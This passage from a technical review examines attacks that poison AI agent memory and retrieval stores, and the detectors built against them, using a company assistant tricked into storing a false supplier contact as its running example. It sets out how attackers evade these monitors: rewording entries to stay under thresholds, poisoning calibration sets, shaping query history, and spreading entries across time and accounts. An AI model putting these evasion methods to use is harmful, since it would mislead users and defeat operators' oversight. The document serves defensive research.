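Gowda estimates ρ from how well MEMSAD ranks poisoned entries above benign ones. The estimate is 1.93 for MINJA, which attacks through ordinary queries, and 1.27 for InjecMEM, which attacks through a single interaction. These values give minimum error rates of about 17% and 26%. The paper also lists a minimum of between one and three calibration entries for "reliable detection" of the attacks tested, where "reliable" means that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to no more than 5%. This contradicts the formula above, which gives a sum of at least 33% at ρ = 1.93, regardless of the number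 of calibration entries.

### Results on three attacks

Gowda tested MEMSAD on a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, including reminders, preferences and facts, with 50 benign entries for calibration and κ = 2. The third attack was AgentPoison, which relies on a trigger phrase in the user's query. The next table gives the results alongside those of two other defences, a watermark and a set of fixed topic probes that flags entries resembling 16 prepared queries. Retrieval success, measured with no defence active, is the share of 100 targeted queries for which at least one poisoned entry reached the top five.

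| Attack | Poisoned entries | Retrieval success | Detected by MEMSAD | Detected by topic probes | Detected by watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, trigger in the query | 5 | 100% | 0%, or 100% with trigger-aware calibration | 100% | 100% |
| MINJA | 10 | 14% | 40% | 7% | 100% |
| InjecMEM | 15 | 7% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The detection rates of 40% and 20% are close to the 47% and 23% that the normal model predicts for κ = 2, but they are based on very few entries. Four detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. In other experiments in the paper, MEMSAD's detection rate for MINJA was 80–100%. Gowda attributes the higher rates to different sets of poisoned entries and different calibration.

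How well an alert threshold works against AgentPoison depends on whether the calibration queries contain the trigger phrase. The attacker chooses that phrase, so a defender would normally see it only when someone uses it, and the poisoned entry may already be in the store by then.

The experiment also raised AgentPoison's measured retrieval success from 25% to 100% by including the trigger in the queries, as the attack's design specifies. Gowda points out that some earlier reproductions had left it out. For MINJA and InjecMEM, retrieval success was much higher in a store of 200 entries, at 65% and 50%, than in the main test's store of 1,000. But a larger store does not always offer this protection. When Gowda added encyclopedia passages to the store and asked factual questions about them, MINJA's retrieval success was 58%.

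On Mem0, which has a model rewrite what it stores, the rates fell to 0% for AgentPoison and MINJA and 5% for InjecMEM. Gowda's explanation is that the rewriting removes the wording the attacks depend on. But Mem0 kept Yang and colleagues' poisoned content in most runs, which suggests that this protection is limited.

MEMSAD raised no false alarms in 20 trials with 1,000 benign entries each, and Gowda gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.4% for the false alarm rate. In a separate experiment at the same κ, the rate varied with the choice of calibration queries. It was 9–14% with queries from the right subject area, 37% when only half came from that area, and 95–97% with random or unrelated queries. In a test of six embedding models, one had a false alarm rate of 9–14% and the other five raised no false alarms. Setting the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations evidently does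 not guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

Lowering κ catches more poisoned entries. In the 200-entry store, κ = 1 detected 80% of InjecMEM's entries with 10% false alarms, κ = 2 detected 40% with no false alarms, and κ = 3 detected none. The choice matters most when poison can spread. In a simulation of 20 agents that shared one memory, the poison did not spread when MEMSAD used κ = 1. At κ = 2, MEMSAD missed four of the five original poisoned entries, and the poison reached every agent as quickly as it did with no defence.

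Gowda also tried a more conventional outlier score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an entry lies from the bulk of the benign entries. On Gowda's version of AgentPoison, it did worse than chance at ranking poisoned entries above benign ones, even though the attack uses a separate region of the embedding space. Ordinary memories cover so many subjects that many of them look like outliers too.

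These tests provide little evidence about detecting plain false claims. When simply asked whether each entry was an injection, GPT-4o-mini caught every poisoned entry without a false alarm. Gowda attributes this to the command-like wording of the poisoned text, which a false supplier contact would lack.

### The watermark behind the perfect score

Gowda also reports a combined defence that detected all three attacks completely with no false alarms. It rejects an entry if MEMSAD, the topic probes or the watermark flags it. The paper credits MEMSAD with the perfect result on MINJA, but its own figures do not support this. MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and the topic probes 7%, so together they could have caught 47% at most. The watermark must have caught the rest. (The false alarm rate is also puzzling. The topic probes alone had a rate of 1%, and adding more alarms cannot reduce it.)

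A watermark here is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of an entry. The system adds the pattern to every legitimate entry when writing it, and later rejects any entry without it. In the simulation, the poisoned entries lacked the pattern, so the check found them all. This method works only if the system controls every write and already knows which entries are legitimate.

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent itself writes the false entry. If the company's assistant reads an email about a new accounts contact and decides to store it, the writing software will watermark the false contact like any other entry. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails silently when entries are stored automatically. It remains useful against a different kind of attacker, one who inserts records directly into the database rather than sending emails from outside.

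### Rewording and a shaped history

An attacker who knows μ, σ and κ can also aim to stay just below the threshold. Gowda tested an attacker who reworded each poisoned entry in ways that barely changed its embedding. Between 80% and 100% of the reworded entries evaded detection by the score, depending on the attack, and retrieval success did not change.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers continuous movement through the embedding space. A change of wording is a jump from one text to another, and some jumps are extremely small. The entries' similarity to the target queries fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, so they stayed in the top five.

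By the same reasoning, such a small change can only help entries evade detection if they were already close to the threshold. Many of the originals were probably already below it, since MEMSAD missed 60% of MINJA's entries and 80% of InjecMEM's before any rewording. In another comparison in the paper, MEMSAD still caught 80% of the reworded MINJA entries. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Gowda's extended detector, which also compares character patterns with those of benign entries, raised detection of reworded InjecMEM entries from 0% to 40%.

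MEMSAD also has a certificate, a condition that guarantees it will flag a poisoned entry. The entry's similarity to the target query must exceed that of the closest benign reference entry by more than κσ plus an allowance for calibration error. If the reference set contained the correct contact for a supplier, a false contact worded like it would be hardly any more similar to the query, so the certificate wouldn't apply.

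The certificate also assumes that the target query is in the history and is not unusual there. Gowda notes that colluding users can break this assumption by shaping the history, which voids the certificate. In the company, accounts that ask enough unrelated questions could push the genuine questions about the bearings supplier out of the rolling history, so the false contact would be compared with the wrong questions. A rarely asked question might be missing from the history even without collusion.

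### How many alerts are real?

Suppose the company's assistant writes 2,000 entries a day and two of them are false. Take MEMSAD's detection rate of 40% on MINJA and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the upper end of Gowda's interval. The alarm catches 0.8 false entries a day on average. It also flags 0.4% of the 1,998 honest ones, which is about 8. The share of alerts that are real is

0.8 / (0.8 + 8) ≈ 9%

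so whoever investigates the alerts will find that ten out of eleven concern honest entries. The other 1.2 false entries a day enter the store without any alert.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Because attacks are so rare among ordinary events, he argued, the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system. In the company, even a perfect detection rate would raise the share of real alerts only to about 20%. Changing the false alarm rate has a much larger effect:

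| False alarm rate | False alerts per day | Real alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.4% | 8 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 9% | 180 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

The last row uses the lower of the two rates that Gowda measured with calibration queries from the right subject area. In a later version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warns that it may be impossible in some cases to get the false alarm rate low enough for a substantial share of alerts to be real.

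An operator can also directly control the share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m entries, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k entries with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the expected share of honest entries among the alerts at or below α, even though the p-values share a calibration set. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share of false alerts in a batch, which matters more to an operator with only one batch to investigate.

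The procedure needs a large calibration set when attacks are rare. With α = 10%, it can flag just the two false entries among the day's 2,000 only if both have p-values of at most 2 × 0.1/2,000, or 0.0001. A p-value that small requires at least 9,999 calibration scores, nearly as many as the company's store has entries. With exactly 9,999, both false entries would have to score higher than all the calibration scores.

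### When the calibration set contains poison

The obvious source of a large calibration set is the store itself. If an attacker has already planted entries there, the operator will learn the normal range partly from those entries.

Suppose the company's 999 calibration entries include ten false contacts that all score higher than any honest entry. If a new false contact scores no higher than those ten, at least ten calibration scores are as high as its own. Its p-value is then at least 11/1,000, or 1.1%, so an alarm with a 1% target does not go off. Poisoning about 1% of the calibration set is therefore enough to hide this attack completely, even though the score separates false entries from honest ones perfectly.

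Rules based on the mean and standard deviation are similarly vulnerable, because extreme scores increase both. If 5% of the calibration entries score five standard deviations above the benign mean, a threshold meant to lie two standard deviations above that mean ends up at about 3.2. Detection can become impossible when a method computes its threshold from the records under inspection, as *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* does. If a fifth or more of the records share the same extreme score, none of them can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, however extreme that score is.

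Bashari and colleagues measured the loss on six sets of images with a target false alarm rate of 1%. They added outliers to both the calibration data and the detector's training data. The table gives detection as an approximate share of what the same detector achieved with a clean calibration set. It also includes two ways of cleaning the calibration set. In one, people check the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only confirmed outliers. The other removes as many of the highest-scoring items as there are outliers, without checking them.

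| Outliers in the calibration set | False alarm rate, no cleaning | Detection, no cleaning | Detection after checking the top 50 | False alarm rate after unchecked removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 86% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 65% | 98% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 51% | 91% | 3.6% |

Without cleaning, the false alarm rate stays below its target while detection falls by as much as half. An operator who monitors only false alarms would think the system had improved. Unchecked removal causes the opposite problem, because it also discards honest items with high scores, which sets the threshold too low.

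The particle physics paper *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves that contamination with higher scores than the background can only raise conformal p-values, and describes this as failing safe. That is reasonable in physics, where the error to avoid is announcing a particle that doesn't exist. For the company's store, missing an attack is the more dangerous error, so the same property helps the attacker.

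An attacker could instead plant entries with unusually low scores to lower the threshold and overwhelm the operator with false alarms. This would be much less useful to the attacker than planting high-scoring entries. Bashari and colleagues warn that low-scoring contamination can break the conformal guarantee, but their formula implies that a small amount does little harm. If 50 of the 999 calibration entries were planted and all scored low, the expected false alarm rate would rise from 1% to at most about 1.05%.

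Poison is also easier to look for, because it can hide a later attack from a conformal alarm only if it scores at least as high as that attack. It therefore lies near the top of the calibration scores, where Bashari and colleagues direct the human checks. But their checkers had the true labels of ordinary image collections, and nobody had designed the outliers to deceive them. Someone checking the company's entries would see a supplier's name and a plausible address, and would have to contact the supplier through another channel to verify the address.

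## Does comparing entries with one another expose a coordinated group?

An assistant that has to answer within seconds cannot check an address with the supplier, so it can only compare the entry with the others it has retrieved. If several entries give the same address, that is normally good evidence that the address is right, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose five people independently recorded the bearings supplier's contact, each had a 10% chance of getting it wrong, and there were 20 equally likely wrong addresses. The chance that three or more recorded the same wrong address would be about 1 in 40,000.

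The calculation fails if the entries are not independent. If one attacker supplied three of the five, those three agree because they were written to, and the second and third add no evidence to the first. A check that treats agreement as evidence of truth therefore works only if the attacker's entries are a minority of those it compares.

### From a few passages in a million to three in five

An attacker can easily get a majority of the retrieved passages. Three false passages in a corpus of a million are a negligible poison fraction, but if all three reach the top five for the targeted question, they make up 60% of those five.

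Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack with several passages per question in *PoisonedRAG*. They targeted a system that answers questions using texts retrieved from a corpus, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each target question, they added five false texts to a corpus of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The attacker in this test could not read the corpus, query the LLM or examine the retriever.

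Zou and colleagues required each false text to rank high enough for the system to retrieve it and to lead the model to the false answer even when it was the only context. They produced each text independently, so the five were coordinated only in that they all supported the same answer. An attacker needs no other coordination to win a vote.

### Voting on separate answers

An LLM usually reads all the retrieved passages together, so a single false one can affect how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which prevents this by splitting the passages into small groups, often of one passage each. The model answers the question separately from each group, and the system combines the answers.

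A majority vote can combine the answers to a multiple-choice question. Free-text answers are harder to combine because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next word. In both versions, a false passage has a limited effect however it is worded.

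This limit makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker can insert up to k′ of them, which pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages. If the leading answer among the remaining k − k′ honest passages is more than k′ votes ahead of the next, the attacker cannot change the result. If one of ten retrieved passages is false, the nine honest ones might give six votes for the correct answer and two for another, with one abstention. The lead of four is larger than one, so the correct answer wins whatever the false passage contains. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

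Xiang and colleagues mainly tested this case of one false passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, they could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions. Without an attack, the defence answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Against two existing attacks, including PoisonedRAG, it reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

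They also point out that nobody could reliably answer from the passages alone if the false ones outnumbered the useful honest ones. An honest passage that does not contain the answer adds no vote for it. If the manufacturing company's assistant retrieves one entry with the bearings supplier's correct contact and four on other matters, the correct address leads by only one vote. That lead is too small to guarantee the right answer against even one false contact. Voting protects facts that many honest entries repeat, and a store of supplier details may contain few of these.

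*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting votes. It too has the model answer from each document separately. A second model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. The system builds a graph with one node per document and draws a line between any two documents for which this probability is at least 50%. It selects the largest set of documents with no lines between them, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents, and passes only this set to the first model.

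If the contradiction test never errs and fewer than half of the documents are false, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest ones. For an imperfect test, Shen and colleagues prove the weaker result that the probability of a false document entering the selected set falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. This requires that at most a fifth of the documents are false. The probability that the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must also be less than μ/m, where m is the number of honest documents and μ is a constant below ½. With 16 honest documents out of 20, that limit is about 3%. The theorem also limits how often the test may miss a contradiction between an honest answer and a false one. Most systems retrieve 20 or fewer documents, so a result about large numbers of documents is only a rough guide.

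The theorem also assumes that false answers contradict honest ones, which may not hold when an honest document does not answer the question. Suppose the company's assistant retrieves the correct contact, two false contacts that agree with each other, and two entries about delivery times, which produce the answer "I don't know". Only two of the five entries are false. But if the test does not treat "I don't know" as contradicting an address, the false contacts and the delivery entries form a consistent set of four, while the correct contact and the delivery entries form a set of three. The system would select the larger set, which contains the false address.

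### When the attacker holds the majority

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how often an attacker's passages make up a majority of those retrieved. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they wrote three false passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. The retriever passed five passages to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Over four runs with different random seeds, at least one false passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did, forming a majority, in 52.9%.

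These rates depend on where the attacker's passages enter the system. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues added them directly to a list of 50 candidates, from which the retriever chose five. When they instead put the passages in the corpus, where an initial keyword search had to find them, the rates fell to 76.6% and 19.9%. A false majority became much rarer but still occurred for about one targeted question in five.

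They also tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Because the answers were only a few words long, both methods reduced to the same rule of choosing the most common answer, and their outputs were identical. The attack success rate, measured over cases with at least one false passage in the top five, depended heavily on the number of false passages:

| False passages among the five retrieved | Attack success against the voting rule |
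|---|---|
| One | 22.8% |
| Two | 51.9% |
| Three | 59.1% |

Across all these cases, the voting rule reduced the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 51.2%. It reduced accuracy on these questions by more, from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not refute either guarantee. Three false passages out of five are more than half, and two out of five are more than a fifth. Two false passages that agree can also win against three honest ones if the honest ones give different answers or none. The voting rule did much better when the system retrieved 20 passages. Attacks then succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% without a defense. Three false passages would be only 15% of the evidence in that case. Retrieving more passages helps if the additional ones contain the answer, which they would not in the company's store.

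The same condition applies to agent memory. *A-MemGuard* (2025) describes a defence that compares the reasoning an agent derives from each of several related memories and flags any that deviates from the consensus. The defence also stores lessons from the failures it detects. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks, but this result is unlikely to hold when most of the related memories are false.

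In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested A-MemGuard against forged entries that support one another. With this defense in place, the attack still succeeded in all 50 trials on a health-record agent. Its success rate fell from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. With 50 trials each, these differences could be due to chance.

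### Copies, paraphrases and the choice of threshold

If agreement can be a sign of attack, a defender could look for entries that are suspiciously alike. The simplest measure is word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Invoices go to Maria Lopez" and "Maria Lopez handles billing" make nearly the same claim, but they share two of their seven distinct words, so their word overlap is 0.29.

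*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared two kinds of false group on 500 questions. Each group had six passages supporting one wrong answer. The passages were nearly identical in the copied groups and had an average word overlap of 0.27 in the reworded groups. The cosine thresholds in the table apply to embeddings from the e5 model. The false alarm rate is the share of pairs of honest passages on the same topic whose similarity exceeds the threshold.

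| Measure and threshold | Copied groups detected | Reworded groups detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Cosine similarity, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Cosine similarity, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine similarity, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The zero for word overlap was almost guaranteed, because Lee and Kim had already discarded groups with an overlap above 0.60 when they built the benchmark. The result is still relevant to real attacks, since an attacker who knows the threshold can filter entries the same way. The word-overlap alarm would have looked perfect if it had been tested only on copied passages.

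Raising the cosine threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces detection of reworded groups from 85.8% to 2.0%. Detection of copied groups stays at 100%, so a test that used only copies would not reveal this drop.

A threshold of 0.95 may be a worse compromise than it looks, because its detection rate is per group while its 1.8% false-alarm rate is per pair. Six passages form 15 pairs. If one similar pair is enough to flag a group, and pairs behave independently, six honest passages on one topic would trigger an alarm with a probability of 1 − 0.982¹⁵, or about 24%. Real pairs are correlated, so the actual rate is probably lower, but it could still be far above 1.8%.

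The benchmark also tested a filter that flags text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can predict easily. The filter flagged over 95% of both kinds of group, but Lee and Kim report no false alarm rate for it. It may also flag a lot of ordinary, fluent writing.

Varied wording also made the false passages more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each question, including six false ones and two that supported the correct answer. The model gave the attacker's answer in 4.0% of cases when the false passages were copied and in 22.8% when they were reworded. One possible reason is that reworded passages look more like independent evidence.

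The copies still did a lot of damage. The model declined to answer 38.2% of the time and gave some other wrong answer 41.4% of the time. It was correct only 16.4% of the time, compared with 19.2% for reworded passages. An attacker who only wants to make the company's assistant useless could use copies, but one who wants payment letters sent to a particular address has reason to vary the wording. The comparison used one model and a fixed mix of passages, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

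### How CoordGuard scores a group

Li and colleagues propose CoordGuard, a defence that looks for a group of retrieved passages that are similar both to the question and to one another. It doesn't need examples of poison or the correct answer. Suppose the company's assistant retrieves three false contacts, the correct contact and an entry about payment terms. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

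CoordGuard first computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the question and each passage i, and the similarity Sᵢⱼ between each pair of passages. It then weights each pair by its less relevant member:

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

This lowers the value of pairs that resemble each other but have little to do with the question. Suppose the question has a similarity of 0.90 to each false contact, 0.85 to the correct one and 0.80 to the payment terms. If the false contacts have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, each pair of them gets 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If each false contact has a similarity of 0.80 to the correct one, those pairs get 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Pairs that include the payment terms have a similarity of 0.75 and get 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

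The next step adjusts for the fact that some questions produce higher similarities than others. CoordGuard subtracts the median of all the pair values and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median:

Zᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ − median) / MAD

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Unlike a mean, a median hardly moves when a few values are extreme. In the example, the ten pairs have a median of 0.68 and a MAD of 0.08. A pair of false contacts gets (0.855 − 0.68)/0.08 ≈ 2.2, a pair of a false contact and the correct one gets 0, and pairs with the payment terms get −1.

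CoordGuard links every pair with a value above 1 and treats passages connected by links as a group. Here the three false contacts form a group, and the other two entries remain single. If no group forms, all the passages go to the model. Otherwise each group C gets a score:

Φ(C) = (average similarity within C) × (average similarity to the question) × log(1 + number of passages in C)

The false contacts score 0.95 × 0.90 × log 4 ≈ 1.19, using the natural logarithm. Finally, a gate removes the highest-scoring group if its score exceeds an alert threshold. The always-filter setting has no threshold, so CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group whenever one exists.

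The median is a poor baseline when most pairs consist of two false entries. Among five entries, three false contacts form only three of the ten pairs, but four form six, so the median is then the similarity of a false pair. If all the false pairs are equally similar, none stands out and CoordGuard finds no group. Real similarities vary, so the failure would be less complete. When Li and colleagues inserted five false passages per question instead of three, the attack success rate with always-filtering rose from 17.9% to 38.3%.

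### What the filter removes

The next table gives the main results for Natural Questions. An attack again counts as successful if at least one false passage reached the top five. Contriever, like e5, is an embedding model. The percentiles are based on scores from a benign calibration set.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Voting rule | 21.6% | 51.2% |
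| CoordGuard, always filtering, e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| CoordGuard, conformal gate at 10%, e5 | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| CoordGuard, gate at 80th percentile, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| CoordGuard, gate at 95th percentile, Contriever | 33.0% | 44.4% |

Always filtering with e5 reduces attack success by more than two-thirds, but accuracy without an attack falls from 32.8% to 19.2%. The filter removes about half of the five passages on average and acts on 90% of benign questions. With so much deletion, some of the benefit might come from simply giving the model less to read. Li and colleagues checked this by deleting the same number of passages at random, which left attack success at 46.9%, compared with 13.8% when CoordGuard chose the passages. (This comparison leaves out cases in which no group formed.)

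More conventional outlier filters did much worse than removing the selected group, which eliminated all the poison in 73% of attacks. Removing isolated passages did so in 17%, and removing the passages least relevant to the question did so in 8%. Coordinated false passages are near the centre of what the system retrieves, so outlier filters tend to miss them.

Filtering can stop the attacker's answer without producing the correct one. Where the attack had previously succeeded, always filtering led to the correct answer in 21.0% of cases and to another wrong answer in 60.8%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers in the previously successful cases to 40.2%, but the lower ranks in that experiment contained no poison by design. When the replacements came from a deeper ranking that still contained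 false passages, attack success returned to 45.3%.

The gate avoids much of the loss in accuracy. Li and colleagues set it using conformal p-values from 500 benign questions and a target false alarm rate of 10%. The gate then acted on 10% of clean questions, as intended, and on 51% of attacked ones. Accuracy without an attack was 30.8%, close to the undefended level, but the attack still succeeded in 32.5% of cases.

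When attacks are rare, most of the gate's interventions will still affect honest questions. Because CoordGuard acts automatically, these interventions make some answers worse but don't take up staff time, so they matter less than false alarms that staff have to investigate.

### Why honest entries look alike

The gate cannot do much better because honest passages also form groups. Some resemblance is a consequence of retrieval itself. If two passages both have a cosine similarity of at least c to the question, the angle between them is at most twice the angle whose cosine is c. Their similarity to each other is therefore at least

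2c² − 1

which is 0.62 for c = 0.9. Passages on the same subject are usually closer than this minimum, since they mention the same people, places and products.

Li and colleagues tested seven embedding models and found that, depending on the model, a randomly chosen attacked question scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one in 66–74% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%. None of the seven models separated attacked questions from benign ones well.

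The overlap does the most harm when the answer depends on one group of similar passages. In 80% of the benign Natural Questions cases where CoordGuard reduced accuracy, the group it removed consisted of the only supporting passages. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of cases, so removing duplicates beforehand would not help much. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, always filtering reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The supporting passages there may be less alike because they cover different subjects.

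Suppose the company's bearings supplier really changes its accounts contact, and three employees tell the assistant in the same week. The three new entries will be relevant, similar and in agreement. CoordGuard might delete them and leave the outdated contact as the only evidence. The entries' wording doesn't show whether three people learnt of the change independently or one attacker used three accounts.

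SeCon-RAG, another filter that Li and colleagues tested, makes the opposite choice and trusts agreement. It divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. Under their attack, that cluster often contained the false passages, and the attack success rate was 40.7%, compared with 15.3% for CoordGuard in the same comparison. SeCon-RAG's rule would probably work better for an honest update from three employees.

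### One false passage, and attackers who adapt

An attacker can also avoid forming a group by using a single false passage. Li and colleagues ran a controlled test that kept the question and the honest passages fixed and varied only the number of false ones. With always filtering, attack success was 21.3% with one false passage, but 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Without a defence, one false passage already succeeded in 48.4% of cases, so adding two more, which raised this to 57.8%, brought the attacker little. (Even the single passage did worse against CoordGuard than with no defence, presumably because the filter sometimes grouped it with honest passages and deleted them all.)

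Attacks with one passage are also practical. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one false text per question and still reports better results than existing attacks. Attackers may therefore respond to an alarm for coordination by using single entries. That would help the defender where many honest entries can outweigh one false one, but not in the case of the bearings supplier's contact.

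Li and colleagues also tried to defeat CoordGuard with several changes to the false passages:

- Paraphrasing made the group easier to detect.
- A generator that produced less closely coordinated passages raised attack success against always filtering to 29.0%.
- When the attacker chose among candidate passages to get a low group score, attack success rose from 18.0% to 21.9%. Choosing for both a low score and persuasiveness raised it from 16.6% to 22.5%.
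- Passages that supported the same wrong answer with conflicting evidence were more effective against an undefended model, at 67.8% compared with 55.8%. Against CoordGuard they achieved 14.4%, about the same as ordinary false passages.

The group still formed despite conflicting evidence because each passage named the subject of the question. It formed in 94.4% of cases even when the three passages supported three different wrong answers. CoordGuard evidently detects passages that resemble one another around a question, whether or not they agree on the answer. This helps against attackers who vary their arguments, but it also explains why honest passages are at risk. The experiments did not cover entries that are harmless on their own and mislead only in combination, which might share too little wording to form a group.

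The always-filter setting is hard to evade because, unlike the gate, it has no threshold. When the gate's threshold was set at the 95th percentile, choosing passages with low scores reduced the share of attacked questions on which the gate acted from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded in 50.5% of cases. At the 80th percentile, the same strategy gave the attacker no measurable advantage. This is probably because attackers could lower the score only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.81 on average, which matters only if many attacks score just above the threshold.

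Li and colleagues point out that none of these attackers optimised the passages directly against the complete system. The models that answered the questions were also all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results are therefore closer to a lower bound on what a capable attacker could do.

### Who wrote the entries, and when

If wording cannot separate coordinated entries from honest ones, their provenance might. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, use three pieces of metadata for each retrieved entry: who wrote it, when, and in what context, such as a particular session. From these they calculate

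- the share of pairs of entries written within a set time of each other,
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries, and
- the largest share of entries with the same context.

Suppose the company's assistant retrieves four entries about the supplier, three of them written from one account in one session within a few seconds. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so the first value is 0.50. The four entries have two writers, so the second value is also 0.50. The third is 0.75. MemShield combines the three values into one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean sets of entries. Otherwise, an LLM judges each entry, and MemShield applies a conformal threshold to its answers.

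Deshmukh and colleagues tested MemShield on 48 combinations of models, retrievers and datasets. It detected 99% of the poisoned sets on average, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%. Checking the metadata alone also detected 99%, while the LLM judge alone detected 38%, so the second stage added almost nothing to detection. It did add false alarms, because a set of honest entries has to pass both stages. Each stage wrongly flags about 5% of honest sets, so together they can flag up to about 10%.

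The high detection rate partly follows from how the study defines an attack. Its threat model covers only poisoned entries that share writers, arrive in a burst and reuse a context, the three things the detector measures. Datasets such as Natural Questions don't record which user stored a passage in an agent's memory, so the experimenters presumably assigned this metadata themselves. Honest entries in a real store could look much more suspicious. An accounts employee who spends an afternoon updating supplier details would produce many entries with the same writer, time and context.

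An attacker who knows the features can also avoid them. Detection fell to 87% when the attacker spread the entries over time, to 73% when the attacker used a different writer for each entry, and to 47% when the attacker evaded all three features. In that last case, the entries still support the same false address, and the assistant still retrieves them together. Deshmukh and colleagues nevertheless argue that such an attack amounts to unrelated single entries, which they exclude from their scope.

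This evasion takes some effort, because the attacker needs several accounts, or several employees who forward the same false information, to make the entries come from different writers. Spreading the entries over time only requires waiting.

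## Can gradual poisoning stay below a drift alarm?

If an attacker plants one false entry a day instead of many at once, each day looks almost like any other, and an alarm that judges each day separately will rarely go off. A defender can respond by adding up small differences over time. Factories have long used such methods to find machines that are slowly going out of adjustment, and the same calculations work for a knowledge store. But engineers designed these methods to detect faults, and an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to the alarm.

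### What to monitor

A drift measure needs a number that the operator can compute every day and compare with a baseline. One candidate is the centroid of the store, which is the average c of all its embeddings. If an attacker adds m entries to a store of N, the centroid moves by

m/(N + m) × ‖ē − c‖

where ē is the average embedding of the new entries. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so four false contacts for the bearings supplier would move the centroid of the company's 10,000 entries by at most 0.0008. A batch of honest entries about a new product line could move it much further. If the assistant overwrites the correct contact with a false one in the same words, the centroid hardly moves at all.

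The operator could also have a model compare each new entry with the existing entries on the same subject and count the contradictions. A false contact raises this count directly, but so does a real change to a supplier's details.

Another option is to ask the assistant a fixed set of test questions every day and count how many answers differ from approved ones. A question about the bearings supplier's contact would reveal the attack as soon as the assistant started giving the false address. The method misses attacks on suppliers the questions don't cover, and an attacker who learns the list can pick one of those suppliers.

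Suppose the company counts how many of the 2,000 entries its assistant writes each day contradict an existing entry. This count, x_t on day t, has a mean of μ = 16 and a standard deviation of σ = 4.

### Three monitors of change

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single observation x_t is more than, say, 3σ from μ. For the company, this means an alarm on any day with more than 28 contradictions or fewer than 4, whatever the counts on earlier days.

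An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent days the most weight and older days less and less:

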